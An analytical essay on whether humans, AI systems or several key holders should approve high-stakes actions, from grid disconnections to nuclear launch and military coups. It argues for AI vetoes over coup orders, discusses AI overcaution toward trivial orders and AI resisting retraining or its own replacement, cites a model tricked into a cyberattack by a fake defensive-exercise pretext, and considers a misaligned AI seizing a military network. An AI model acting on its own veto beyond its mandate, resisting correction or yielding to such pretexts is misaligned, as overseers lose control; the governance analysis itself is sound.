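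Santoro offers no data comparing people with machines, and the argument assumes that the person knows no more than the system. But the duty engineer might learn something the system doesn't know by phoning the software supplier about last night's update. Deciding the balance beforehand also lets people set the policy but removes their veto over the individual act. Losing that veto is easier to accept for a stream of rapid decisions than for a nuclear launch, where leaders may have only minutes but, as Shanahan notes, may also have days or weeks.

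An AI can warn the engineer without holding a veto. If the engineer would behave the same way whether or not the AI has a veto, the veto changes the result only when the engineer hears the AI's objection and goes ahead anyway. Let q be the share of those cases in which the AI is right. Using the earlier figures of 1 unit of harm for a needless blackout and 4 for leaving a real attacker connected, the veto prevents q units of harm per case on average and causes 4(1 − q). It helps only if q is above 80%, which is hard to achieve if the engineer already listens to good warnings.

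The answer is very different when acting wrongly is much worse than waiting. If a mistaken action did 100 times as much harm as a mistaken delay, an AI veto would help even if the AI were right in only about 1% of the cases where a person overruled it. This is a problem for the view that humans should have the final say, because its supporters hold it most firmly for irreversible decisions such as a nuclear launch. A simple comparison of errors may favor the AI veto for those decisions, so supporters have to argue from accountability, legitimacy and the danger of misuse instead.

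### Better human decisions without an AI key

Supporters can reply that the person needs better information, more time and practice at refusing. Shanahan wants leaders to know what part AI played in any intelligence or recommendation they receive, and would require analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Without that disclosure, a leader trying to guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too much, may not realize that the advice came partly from a machine.

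More time can let people reject bad ideas. AI Frontiers notes that many of the most dangerous options in the Cuban Missile Crisis came up in the frantic early days, and that US leaders later discarded them. Designers can sometimes create time by making the first step small and reversible. The grid operator might let the engineer isolate one line for ten minutes, leaving the rest of the substation connected, while the supplier checks the update.

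Too many decisions can overwhelm a person as easily as one urgent decision can. Pistillo and colleagues report that people at Anthropic review about 50 flagged records of AI activity a week. At that rate, they would need almost two years to review 5,000 flags from a single incident. An AI may also keep running long after review begins. In one incident at OpenAI, a person began looking at an alert within three minutes, but the company took about two and a half hours to end the run. It is therefore easier to give humans a meaningful veto over a few major decisions than over everything an AI does.

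For those major decisions, Pistillo and colleagues propose mixing deliberately flawed proposals with real ones and counting how many of the flawed ones the responsible people reject. US airport security already projects images of fake weapons onto screeners' live X-ray feeds to see how often they notice them. Such tests probably make people look more careful than they are, because some will suspect they are being tested. They could still reveal an approver who almost never refuses. The leading AI companies have not published comparable tests of their human reviewers. Anthropic did not extensively evaluate its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work.

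Better information and training do not help if the person giving approval intends harm. Someone planning to seize power with the help of AI would want a scheme that required only one human approval. That danger is a main reason to require the AI's consent as well.

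## The case for requiring an AI's consent as well

A general who wants to overthrow a government needs soldiers to carry out the orders, and the attempt may fail if enough of them refuse. In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, written for the research organization Forethought, Torges (2026) describes this possibility of refusal as a safety valve and warns that armed forces lose it when they replace people with machines that always obey. Requiring an AI's consent is one way to restore this safeguard.

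Officers at each level of command break an order such as "take and hold this island" into smaller orders, until somebody is steering a ship to a set of coordinates. They nearly always obey, because an army whose members all followed their own judgment could not act together. But they can question an order that doesn't fit what they see on the ground, delay a reckless one, and refuse one that is manifestly unlawful. A corrupt order from the top therefore does not automatically reach every unit.

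The best-known person to hold back in this way is probably Stanislav Petrov. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) retells his story. In 1983 a Soviet early warning system detected what looked like an American missile launch. Petrov, the officer who received the alarm, correctly believed it was false and did not alert his superiors. The case shows how much can depend on a subordinate who is free to hold back, but since Petrov was correcting a computer, it is not evidence that an AI would have done as well.

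### What obedient machines take away

The US Air Force is developing drones that fly with a crewed aircraft and take directions from it. Human wingmen can hesitate or refuse an order, which these drones will not do. Torges expects the next step to be a lead machine that receives an objective, such as suppressing the air defenses in a sector, and assigns the individual maneuvers to a swarm. With each step, the lowest-ranking human is one level higher in the chain of command. In the extreme case, one person directs a network that carries out any order from the top, so whoever holds or hacks that position controls the whole force. A misaligned AI high in the network could do the same. The risk grows well before that point because it depends on how few people or systems control a decisive share of the force.

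Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar had already made the political side of this argument in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Even dictators rely on other people, whose reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders has long limited what leaders can do. AI systems loyal to one person would remove that limit. This could happen without anyone planning a coup. In one of the report's scenarios, a country under threat rushes to buy robot soldiers. The manufacturers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state but give them no clear guidance on which comes first, and the robots then obey some illegal orders.

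History only partly supports this argument. The report notes that mature democracies rarely see even an attempted military coup, because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect others to do the same. But it also counts more than 200 coups between 1950 and 2010 that succeeded despite any reluctance people felt. Human refusal is an unreliable check, and an AI key might be stronger or weaker than the human key it replaced.

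### Three safeguards from nuclear command

Nuclear states have long had to manage overwhelming force controlled by a handful of people. Torges draws three kinds of safeguards from their experience. Integrity of command ensures that the force acts only on genuine orders, by authenticating them cryptographically and protecting the systems that carry them. Containment limits how much of the force any one node can reach and avoids a weakness that all the parts share. Soundness of command checks the order itself, either by requiring more than one party to agree before the force can act or by letting subordinates refuse on narrow grounds such as illegality.

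Commanders have good reason to want integrity and containment, which stop hackers and faulty AI systems from taking over their forces. But soundness of command restricts the commanders themselves, and they usually have to agree before anyone can introduce it. Torges therefore expects them to resist it.

Yet soundness is the most important safeguard against a coup from the top. Authentication doesn't help when the general's order is genuine. Containment helps if no officer commands very much, but the Forethought report points out that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening.

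The additional check could consist entirely of people. The same report recommends that orders pass through several officials in the normal hierarchy, or need approval from several senior officials, with possible vetoes for judges. Requiring an AI's consent would add a different kind of check, because the AI that runs the vehicles is present wherever an order is carried out, whereas an official can stop only the orders they receive.

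People and machines also yield to different kinds of pressure. Baumgartner, Chamberlin and colleagues (2026), in *When Military Leaders Fear Speaking Up, Everyone Is at Risk*, argue that military leaders must be able to challenge questionable orders without fearing retaliation. An AI has no career or family to threaten. A plotter could hack, mislead or retrain it, but would need other methods to defeat the human key holder. Retraining is the most worrying threat to the AI because one change to a model, perhaps by a supplier with its own loyalties, can alter every copy, whereas winning over an army means persuading thousands of people.

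### Law as the ground for refusal

An AI key holder needs a standard for deciding when to refuse. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that designers build AI agents to obey human laws. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) applies the idea to government. It argues that before officials entrust AI agents with public power, someone should verify that the agents will obey the law "even when instructed not to."

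O'Keefe's earlier post, *Law-Following AI 1*, gives a fuller definition. A law-following AI complies rigorously with a defined set of human rules, interprets them as a lawyer would, and assumes they apply to it as they would to a person. It does this whether or not the person it works for wants it to. O'Keefe does not argue that AI should follow every law, which would be hard and unnecessary, so the idea is compatible with a veto covering only a few serious offenses.

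*The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025), a critical review of the proposal, identifies the proposal's central innovation as legal actorship without legal personhood, meaning that an AI agent could bear legal duties without gaining the full rights of a legal person. This separation would be useful in an authorization scheme because an AI could have a duty to refuse a coup order without having a right to keep its key.

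Relying on the law also partly answers the objection that an AI's refusals would impose its developer's values, since legislatures write the law and courts interpret it. But a court may take months to rule, and a military order may need an answer in minutes. The AI could judge legality itself or accept the answer of human lawyers. *Hard cases for AI behavioural design* (Davidson, 2026) describes situations that make this choice difficult but offers no solutions, so the answers that follow are inferences.

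### Four hard cases

General Rennick commands a corps of armored vehicles, drones and robotic units through an AI that can direct all of them without physical human involvement. Rennick tells the AI that foreign intelligence has compromised the civilian government, then orders it to secure the Capitol, the White House and the Pentagon, jam congressional communications and disperse protesters.

An AI that judged legality itself would probably refuse. It could not check the story about foreign intelligence, but even if the story were true, it would not give a general the legal authority to take over the government. An AI that deferred to lawyers would keep the corps where it was until a lawyer answered, and an honest lawyer would also conclude that the general had no such authority. Either approach should work here, provided that the general does not choose the lawyer.

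**The corrupted memorandum.** Rennick gives the same order but now has an authentic memorandum from the Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department whose opinions the executive branch treats as binding. According to the memorandum, the Insurrection Act, which allows a president to use troops inside the country, permits the deployment. The AI considers the reasoning unsound and has no other evidence that anyone has invoked the Act. It doesn't know that the office's new head is an associate of Rennick.

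An AI that deferred to the office would send the corps and might help carry out a coup. One that judged for itself would refuse, rightly in this case, but it would also put its own reading of the law above a legitimate legal authority's. It might do so again when the authority was honest and the AI was wrong.

Deference also reduces the effective number of veto holders. If the AI approves whatever the office declares lawful, then whoever controls the office also controls the AI's veto. As a partial solution, the AI could accept the office's legal reading of the Act but still wait for proof, through another channel, that the president had in fact invoked it. That would stop a general with one corrupt lawyer, but if the president had joined the plot, the AI would also need to hear from a court or Congress.

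In a hypothetical distant future, autonomous units carry out every US military order without question, but command is still spread among thousands of officers, so directing the whole force requires many people to cooperate. An AI then receives a lawful and fully authenticated order to merge all command into one terminal. Anyone who held that terminal, even a thief, could direct the entire military.

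The order is legal, so the AI consents whether it reads the statutes itself or asks a lawyer. To refuse, it would have to disobey its legitimate chain of command with no evidence of bad intent. Human officers have a similar gap in their guidance. According to *The Discipline of Refusal* (Shulkitas, 2026), US military doctrine has a rule that officers should refuse manifestly unlawful orders, but no comparable rule for lawful orders that raise constitutional concerns.

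Present law provides no grounds for stopping the terminal. The Forethought report suggests a rule that would, which is that no single person should direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. If a legislature enacted that rule, the order to build the terminal would be illegal, and an AI could refuse it under either approach. Without such a law, an AI that refused would be enforcing a limit that no public authority had adopted.

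Davidson also lists a slow chain of command among the cases where the usual ways of deferring to people fail. Suppose an automated air defense unit detects drones that will hit a hospital in ninety seconds, and the officer who must approve firing takes four minutes to reply. An AI that judged legality itself might correctly conclude that shooting the drones down was lawful. But if the scheme requires both the AI and the officer to consent, the AI can only consent and wait for the officer. If it also had to consult a lawyer, the wait could be longer.

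Requiring an AI's consent as well does not make human approval any faster. To respond more quickly, commanders could approve certain defensive actions in advance and let the AI decide alone, within fixed limits, when to take them. That would give the AI more power than a veto does, so the limits would need to be tight.

### Refusing to take part and holding a lock

When Rennick's AI refuses to move the corps, it exercises a veto in the strict sense only if nothing can move without its approval. If the general can have crews drive the vehicles by hand, or can use another AI, the first AI has only refused to take part.

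Letting an AI refuse to take part is easier to defend than giving it a veto, because refusal gives it no power to stop people from acting without it. But refusal may also achieve little. One soldier's refusal matters partly because the next soldier may refuse too. If a general attempting a coup can load a more obedient model within an hour, the AI's refusal delays the coup by an hour at most. Refusal can also amount to a veto by accident if the same AI runs every vehicle and nobody has kept the manual controls. Designers should find out how long it would take to carry out an order without the AI, since that determines how strong its refusal is.

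A lock gives more protection, but it needs a rule for overriding or replacing the AI. Otherwise, a single mistake could keep an army in its barracks during an invasion. The commander must not be able to override the AI alone, since that would make its consent merely advisory, and the AI must not be able to veto its own replacement. Davidson lists submitting to retraining among the things people want from AI, and notes that it can conflict with preventing harm. The conflict is sharpest when the person ordering the retraining is planning a coup.

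One answer is to let people who did not issue the order decide whether to override the AI's refusal. A commander might appeal to two judges from a list drawn up in advance, who could allow that one order within an hour. A legislative committee could replace the model, but only with one that had passed the same tests. The refusal would stand in the meantime, unless the force was defending itself against an attack already under way. A plotter would then have to corrupt the judges or the committee as well as get past the human key holder.

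*Who Can Say No?* (McKee, 2026) offers a test of whether such a rule is real. It says control requires a person who can notice that something is badly wrong, object to the decision, halt the system and undo what it has done, and who would face consequences for failing to act. It also asks organizations to demonstrate their control with a named person, a date, a number, and a stop that somebody has used or tested. For the lock, this would mean naming the judges, setting the deadline and practicing the release. An AI has nothing obvious to lose if it judges badly, which is a good reason to keep accountable people in authority over it.

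### Keeping the veto narrow

Whoever writes the AI's grounds for refusal gains some of the power of its veto. The Forethought report considers options ranging from company policies, which are easy to adopt or drop, to laws, which are hard to pass or repeal. It finds two intermediate options especially practical: published rules for a model's behavior, and contracts between AI companies and governments. A government cannot change a contract on its own, so a leader would find it harder to remove the safeguard quietly. But the contract gives a private company a say in what the army can do. A law has a better claim to legitimacy, though a plotter who controlled the legislature could amend it.

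Publishing the grounds on which an AI would refuse consent could also reassure outsiders. *AI character is a big deal* imagines two countries whose AI systems follow a constitution that both sides have negotiated and can verify. Each country knows what the other's AI will refuse to do, and one government no longer fears that the other will depose it.

Deception is a harder problem. An article from the Modern War Institute describes a cyberattack on roughly thirty organizations, disclosed in November 2025. A state-linked group tricked an AI model into doing most of the work by presenting it as an authorized defensive exercise. A general could tell a military AI a similar story, and the Forethought report warns that leaders might use other AI systems to write convincing justifications for a coup.

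If such a story persuades the AI to consent, humans can still veto the order. The scheme is then no weaker than one without an AI key, unless people have become less careful because they trust the AI to catch bad orders. A deception that makes the AI refuse could be more dangerous. An enemy who convinced a defending army's AI that the army's orders were illegal could stop that army without fighting it. Ordinary testing may not reveal that an AI can be deceived in either way. One reader of Davidson's article commented that a model might behave correctly in every ordinary case without ever having been tested on whether it judges well when the authorities around it are lying.

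An AI that can block a coup might also start blocking trivial actions, such as supply orders with missing paperwork. The Forethought report warns that overly cautious rules would be burdensome, which would make them harder to introduce and easier for someone seeking power to remove. Supporters of an AI key can reply that the veto should cover only a few grave actions, such as using force against the legislature or putting more than a fixed share of the force under one command, and that the grounds for using it should be written down before any dispute.

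Limiting the AI's veto to orders that involve force inside the country could make its refusals much more accurate, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an AI handles a million orders, ten of which belong to an attempted coup. It refuses 99% of the bad orders and wrongly refuses one good order in a thousand. If it can veto any order, it blocks about ten bad orders and a thousand good ones, so only about 1% of its refusals are correct. Now suppose only a thousand of the orders involve force inside the country, including all ten bad ones, and the AI can veto only those. It still blocks about ten bad orders but only about one good one, so roughly 90% of its refusals are correct. These orders are probably harder to judge than average, but even if the AI wrongly refused one good order in a hundred, about half of its refusals would be correct.

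A plotter can use a written list to see what to avoid. Rennick could order the corps to an exercise near Washington on Monday, change its communications plan on Tuesday and send it into the city on Wednesday. Only the last order would clearly fall under the veto, and by then the corps would be a short drive from the Capitol. The Forethought report notes that some misuse becomes visible only across many sessions, and recommends that people log and review patterns of activity. An AI key holder would likewise have to consider the combined effect of a series of orders, which requires more judgment than checking each order against a list.

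## The case for several key holders, by unanimity or by threshold

With one key for a person and one for an AI, a designer has only two rules to choose from. If both must approve, either can block, so a sleeping engineer or a deceived AI can keep the substation connected. If one approval is enough, either can act alone. Three is the smallest number of keys that avoids both problems, because under a two-of-three rule no single key holder can authorize or block an action.

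People who want more than two key holders disagree about how many of them must approve an action. Some want to require every holder's approval, since any one of them might be the only one to notice that an action is harmful. Others want to require approval from only a set number of holders, called a threshold, so that one mistaken or absent holder can't block an action.

### The two costs of a decision rule

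The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock compared such rules in their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*. They asked which rule a self-interested person would choose for a group before knowing what it would have to decide. *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, the chapter on their method (available on Econlib), describes two costs. External costs are the harm a person expects from decisions others make against that person's interest. They fall as the group requires more approvals, and they reach zero under unanimity because a person can refuse anything harmful. Decision-making costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, and they rise with each approval required. The best rule minimizes the sum of the two costs.

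Suppose that five neighboring grid operators share an AI agent that can cut any one of them off from the other four to stop an attack from spreading. Each operator holds a key. Each fears that the others will cut it off needlessly, but also that they will argue while an attack spreads. With invented costs, the comparison might look like this:

| Approvals required | Harm expected from others | Cost of deciding | Total | Total if the harm is ten times as large |
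|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 1 | 41 | 401 |
| 2 | 22 | 3 | 25 | 223 |
| 3 | 11 | 6 | 17 | 116 |
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 16 | 52 |
| 5 | 0 | 35 | 35 | 35 |

Requiring four approvals out of five minimizes the combined burden here, counting both the harm from wrong decisions and the effort of deciding. If a wrong decision did ten times as much harm, requiring unanimity would minimize that burden, even though it makes deciding so much harder.

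Buchanan and Tullock likewise conclude that people will want something close to unanimity for decisions that could damage them severely, such as those that take away property rights, and will accept fewer approvals for ordinary public services. A group should therefore have different rules for different kinds of decision. They also find nothing special about a simple majority. It would deserve special status only if the harm people expect from others' decisions, or the effort of reaching agreement, changed abruptly at the halfway point, and they see no reason to expect that.

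Agreement gets so much harder to reach as the rule approaches unanimity because the last holder has no substitute. If the rule requires approval from four of five grid operators and one demands cheap electricity in return for its signature, the others can turn to the fifth. Under unanimity, they have to meet the demand or give up. A later chapter, Econlib's *The Costs of Decision-Making*, shows that getting everyone in a small group to agree is harder than getting the same number of approvals from a larger group. Some cities, for example, let any 20% of nearby property owners block an exception to the zoning rules. The consent of 80% is much easier to get than the consent of everyone, because a stubborn owner who turns down compensation may not find enough allies to block the exception. By the same reasoning, four approvals would be easier to get from a group of five grid operators than from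 a group of four.

This kind of bargaining is less likely in a control room when the only choice is whether to open a breaker. It matters more when the same holders meet repeatedly, or when they set a rule that will last for years.

The theory leaves out two dangers. External costs fall to zero under unanimity only if each holder can recognize a harmful action, and a shared error could lead all five operators to approve one. Unanimity also protects only the key holders, and the hospital and the households that lose power have no vote.

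Buchanan and Tullock argue that members of a very diverse group fear one another's decisions more, so they want a rule close to unanimity, but they also bargain harder, which makes agreement under such a rule more difficult. A group of people and AI systems might have the same problem if neither could predict what the other would accept, though Buchanan and Tullock were writing about human communities.

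### Rules that already fix a number

Under the US military's "two-person concept", nobody may have access to a nuclear weapon alone, and each of the two people present must be able to tell if the other does something wrong. According to War on the Rocks, almost all nuclear states claim to have a version of this rule. The rule guards against a careless or disloyal officer, but it doesn't require anyone to judge whether a launch is a good idea. Launch crews mainly check that an order is genuine, and in the United States the order comes from the president alone.

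The Congressional Research Service notes that military leaders might try to adjust a president's order to fit the laws of armed conflict, but that there is otherwise no legal barrier to using nuclear weapons first. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* lists reasons to worry about this arrangement, including John F. Kennedy's strong pain medications, Richard Nixon's heavy drinking, and the pressure any president would face in a crisis.

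Several proposals would therefore add keys to the decision itself. *Top Scientists Release Plan for Changing US Nuclear-Use Protocol* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2018) describes one that would require the consent of the vice president and the speaker of the House, the next two officials in the line of succession. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2020) proposes that two high-level officials each give a yes or no to the attack plan the president has selected. Either could refuse because the order was illegal, the president seemed mentally unfit, or a launch was unwise. This is a three-of-three rule, and the yes-or-no format makes the decision easier because the three don't have to negotiate a plan.

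Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, described a narrower version in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A*. It would apply only to first use and would add the secretary of defense and the attorney general as key holders. The attorney general would have to certify that the order did not violate the rules of war, and so could veto it only on legal grounds. These two keys would be less independent than those of the vice president and the speaker, because a president can dismiss a cabinet member who refuses.

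*Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, an article in the National Security Law Journal, observes that reform proposals largely leave retaliation to the president, and considers this appropriate because there is so little time once an attack has begun. In Buchanan and Tullock's terms, decision costs are much higher during an attack than before a first strike. An extra key also seems more useful before a first strike than before retaliation if, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?* argues, a miscalculated launch is now a greater risk than a massive attack by another nuclear power.

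The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* reports a precedent for unanimity at the top in Pakistan, where launch orders require consensus in a council modeled on a board of directors. But any unanimity rule needs a plan for a holder who dies or can't be reached. Otherwise, an enemy could disable a three-of-three scheme by killing the speaker of the House. War on the Rocks describes procedures in some countries that pass launch authority to another institution if something happens to the leader. The 2018 plan could do the same for its extra keys by passing each one down the line of succession.

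The European Union's AI Act also sets a minimum number of human approvers for systems that identify people at a distance, such as cameras that match faces with a list. Under paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 14*, an organization may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The AI system doesn't have a veto, because the organization can still act on other evidence if the system finds no match.

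The requirement has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Mistaken identifications in those fields can lead to arrest or deportation, so the requirement may not apply in some of the cases where people most need it.

It also does not apply yet. An amending law of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, moved the date for this group of high-risk systems to December 2, 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their designs change significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

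Article 14(5) doesn't specify what happens if a reviewer refuses to confirm a match. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 10% of false matches, independently of the others. If two designated reviewers must both confirm, about 1% of false matches get through. If the organization can ask up to five reviewers until two confirm, the requirement becomes a two-of-five rule, and about 8% get through. An organization could prevent this by naming the two reviewers in advance and treating either one's refusal as final.

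### How many it takes to approve and to block

Under a k-of-n rule, an action needs approval from k of the n holders, so blocking it takes n − k + 1 refusals. If only n − k holders refuse, the remaining k can still approve it.

The next table applies this to the five grid operators. It also shows how often each rule would approve good and harmful actions if each operator independently approved 90% of good actions and 10% of harmful ones. The 10% of good actions that an operator does not approve include cases where it does not answer in time.

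| Rule | Needed to approve | Needed to block | Good actions approved | Harmful actions approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 99.1% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 | 91.9% | 0.046% |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 59.0% | 0.001% |

If two equally accurate holders both had to agree, they would approve 81% of good actions and 1% of harmful ones. The three-of-five rule does better on both counts. Adding key holders can therefore reduce both false approvals and false blocks, as long as they don't each have a veto. The advantage would be smaller if the holders tended to make the same errors.

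Requiring unanimity nearly eliminates harmful approvals but blocks many more good proposals. If good and harmful proposals are equally common, moving from four of five to five of five is worthwhile only if approving a harmful action is more than 729 times as bad as blocking a good one. A nuclear first strike might meet that condition. Disconnecting a substation would not, because a needless blackout was the smaller harm in the earlier example. Unanimity would be easier to justify if harmful proposals were much more common than good ones.

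### A set of rules for AI chips

A scheme can also require joint approval for changing the rules that govern later actions. *Part III* of the proposal for rule-enforcing AI chips mentioned earlier (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes such a scheme for states. A special processor on each AI chip would check what the chip was running. It might block the training of a model above a certain size unless the model had passed safety checks. The processor would accept new rules only with the right cryptographic signatures.

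In the basic version, the approvers are a few major states or groups of states, and all must sign. Aarne and Petrie favor unanimity here mainly because it makes abuse harder. A coalition could not use the rules to slow a rival's chips, since the rival would refuse to sign.

The disadvantage of unanimity is that the approver most willing to accept risk determines how strict new rules can be. Suppose three blocs agree on the evidence, but the first would support a restriction if the chance of a disaster were above 1%, the second above 5% and the third only above 20%. Under unanimity, no new restriction passes until the chance is above 20%. Adding a fourth bloc could raise that figure but never lower it. Under a two-of-three rule, the figure would be 5%.

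When the proposal is to relax a rule, the most cautious bloc decides instead. Here that is the first bloc, which would keep an existing restriction until the chance of disaster fell to 1%. Between 1% and 20%, the blocs can neither add a missing restriction nor remove an existing one. This range is the unanimity core from veto players theory, and within it the outcome depends heavily on the starting rules.

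Rules on AI would go out of date quickly, so Aarne and Petrie give each update a limited lifetime, such as three months. A chip that has not received a new update by then locks down. This stops owners from carrying on under old rules, but it also means that every chip stops working if the approvers fail to agree on a new update.

An approver could use that threat for blackmail. A week before the rules expired, one bloc might refuse to sign a new update unless the others gave it their best AI technology. The threat would be especially strong if that bloc had secretly found a way around the controls, because the lockdown would then disable everyone's chips but its own.

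To limit this power, Aarne and Petrie would let some of the approvers extend the existing rules. If one signature were enough, no bloc could force a lockdown alone. But a bloc could publicly sign a stricter update, secretly extend the old rules, and keep using them in some of its own data centers. Remote checks could show which rules a chip was running, though the bloc might claim to have lost that chip. Another possible safeguard is to keep each approver's key in hardware that will not sign two conflicting updates.

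The basic version instead requires a majority. With three approvers, any two can extend the rules, so one bloc alone can't cause a lockdown. Two blocs together can still cause one, and could use the threat to make demands of the third. Aarne and Petrie note that some people might welcome this leverage if it forced powerful states to share the benefits of AI or accept stricter safety rules.

The resulting scheme has two thresholds, one for changing the rules and another for keeping them. Other schemes could copy this. For example, the five grid operators might require all five signatures to give their AI agent a new power but only three to renew a power it already has. That would make it too easy to renew a power that has turned out to be dangerous, so the operators might also want a quick way to suspend one.

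Aarne and Petrie also consider using a k-of-n vote to change the rules, with some states holding more votes than others. If a change needs seven of ten votes, a state with four votes can block it alone, but a state with three cannot, because the other seven votes are enough to pass it. A veto therefore takes n − k + 1 votes, not n − k as Aarne and Petrie state.

Major states would probably insist on enough votes for a veto. Without a veto, a state could not stop the others from adopting rules that slowed down a type of chip only it used. Aarne and Petrie think states might accept a pure threshold if they were unsure which of them would be outvoted. Buchanan and Tullock's argument depends on the same uncertainty. That uncertainty may be rare among states, since a country that leads in AI has good reason to expect others to try to restrain it.

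A softer fallback makes either rule easier to accept. A chip with expired rules could switch to the baseline mentioned earlier instead of locking down. The baseline allows small computations and might also allow the use of models that approvers had already judged safe. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights because no later rule could take these uses away. Blackmail would also be less effective, since an approver who refused to sign could no longer shut down ordinary uses of AI. If the baseline allowed most uses other than research, the scheme might not need majority extensions. But major states would still object to losing advanced AI research indefinitely, and early versions of the technology probably could not support a baseline.

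Even with the baseline, unanimity would also let a state that found a way to escape the rules refuse to sign the update that fixed the flaw. That state might then become the only one free of the rules. Partly for this reason, Aarne and Petrie expect that an agreement based on verification would often be more stable. States would monitor one another's chips without jointly controlling them, and if one state cheated, the others could respond at once. This works only if nobody can do irreversible harm before the others find out.

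The chip design also includes a rule in which any single approval is enough. A chip might need an operating license from any one of several major states, so switching off someone's chips would require all of those states to withhold their licenses. With five such states, blocking would take five refusals, whereas under a five-of-five rule a single refusal is enough to block.

### Separate thresholds for people and AI systems

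A plain threshold treats all keys alike, which may not suit a joint human and AI scheme. Suppose the grid operator adds an operations manager and a second checking AI to the control room, so that three humans and two AIs hold keys. Under a three-of-five rule, the engineer and both AIs could disconnect a substation over the objections of the head of security and the manager. The three people could also disconnect it without either AI's approval.

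A rule by class sets separate thresholds for people and AI systems. The operator might require approval from two of the three people and one of the two AI systems. There are three ways to choose the people and two ways to choose the AI system, so six combinations of three holders can approve. No single holder has a veto, but any two of the people can block approval together, as can the two AI systems.

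The next table compares several versions, again assuming that each holder independently approves 90% of good actions and 10% of harmful ones.

| Rule | Smallest groups that can approve | Smallest groups that can block | Good actions approved | Harmful actions approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any 3 of 5 | Any three | Any three | 99.1% | 0.86% |
| 2 of 3 people, AI only advises | Two people | Two people | 97.2% | 2.8% |
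| 2 of 3 people and 1 of 2 AIs | Two people and one AI | Two people, or both AIs | 96.2% | 0.53% |
| 2 of 3 people and both AIs | Two people and both AIs | Two people, or either AI | 78.7% | 0.03% |

Requiring one AI's approval cuts harmful approvals from 2.8% to about 0.5% and lowers the share of good actions approved by only one percentage point. Requiring both AI systems to approve cuts harmful approvals much further but blocks about a fifth of all good actions.

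These figures assume that the two AI systems judge each action independently. If they ran on the same model and always gave the same answer, they would amount to a single AI key with a veto. Under the rule that requires one of two AIs, the scheme would then approve about 87% of good actions instead of 96%, because the second system could no longer approve good actions that the first wrongly refused. Harmful approvals would fall to about 0.3%, because a harmful action would no longer get a second chance to pass the AI check.

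Classes can also protect groups that a majority would otherwise outvote. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could act together as a single approver. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, call for bodies that can veto military and surveillance uses of AI research. They want people from the affected communities to have as much decision power as technical experts and ethicists. If the three groups had equal numbers of seats and decided by majority, the experts and ethicists could still outvote the communities. A separate threshold for community members would prevent that, and would fit Sahoo and colleagues' demand that community objections be able to block a project. Their simple supporting model assumes that every veto is fully enforced, so it is not evidence that these bodies would work.

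Supporters of human control would object to any rule that lets two AI systems stop three people who all agree. The operator could meet that objection by adding a second route to approval, so that an action could pass with either two people and one AI or all three people and no AI. The AI systems could then block an action only if at least one person also refused. Under the same assumptions, this rule would approve 97% of good actions and about 0.6% of harmful ones, so it would stop nearly as many harmful actions as the rule without the second route. To bypass the AI systems entirely, a plotter would need to win over all three people.

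## Do the key holders make the same mistakes?

The approval rates in the last section's tables are based on the assumption that key holders make mistakes independently. If the engineer, the head of security and the checking AI all believe a forged alarm log, three approvals protect the grid no better than one. The number of keys worth having therefore depends on how often all the key holders make the same mistake.

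### The expected loss under unanimity

Suppose the grid operator requires approval from n key holders before anyone can install new control software in every substation at once. A harmful update could black out the region, while blocking a good one leaves the old software running for another day. Let p be the share of proposed updates that are harmful. Let a be the chance that a key holder approves a harmful update, and let b be the chance that a key holder blocks a good one.

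A harmful update gets through only if every key holder approves it. If they err independently, the chance of that is a multiplied by itself n times, or aⁿ. A good update gets through only if nobody blocks it, which has a chance of (1 − b)ⁿ, so the scheme blocks it with a chance of 1 − (1 − b)ⁿ. Multiplying each kind of error by its cost, and by how often the occasion for it arises, gives the expected loss per proposal:

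Loss(n) = p × aⁿ × (cost of a false approval) + (1 − p) × (1 − (1 − b)ⁿ) × (cost of a false block)

Suppose 1% of updates are harmful, and each key holder approves 10% of the harmful ones and blocks 5% of the good ones. A false approval does 1,000 units of harm and a false block does 1.

| Keys | Loss from false approvals | Loss from false blocks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.050 | 1.05 |
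| 2 | 0.100 | 0.097 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.010 | 0.141 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 0.184 | 0.18 |

Three keys are best here. By then so few harmful updates get through that a fourth key holder would mostly block good ones.

All of these inputs are invented, and the answer depends on them. In the earlier example of disconnecting a single substation, a needless blackout had a harm of 1 and leaving a real attacker connected had a harm of 4. With those harms and the same error rates, adding even a second key would do more harm than good unless at least about two thirds of the proposals were harmful.

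### When one mistake fools everyone

Now suppose that 5% of harmful updates fool all the key holders at once, perhaps because an attacker has forged the test results they all rely on. Each key holder still approves 10% of harmful updates overall, so each must independently approve about 5.3% of the rest. The chance that all n approve a harmful update becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053ⁿ.

The expected loss is now about 1.05 with one key, 0.62 with two and 0.64 with three, so two keys are best. Adding keys cannot bring the loss below 0.5, because the harmful updates that fool everyone add 0.01 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 0.5 to it. An operator who tested each key holder alone would not notice that they make the same mistakes, since each approves 10% of harmful updates whether or not they err together.

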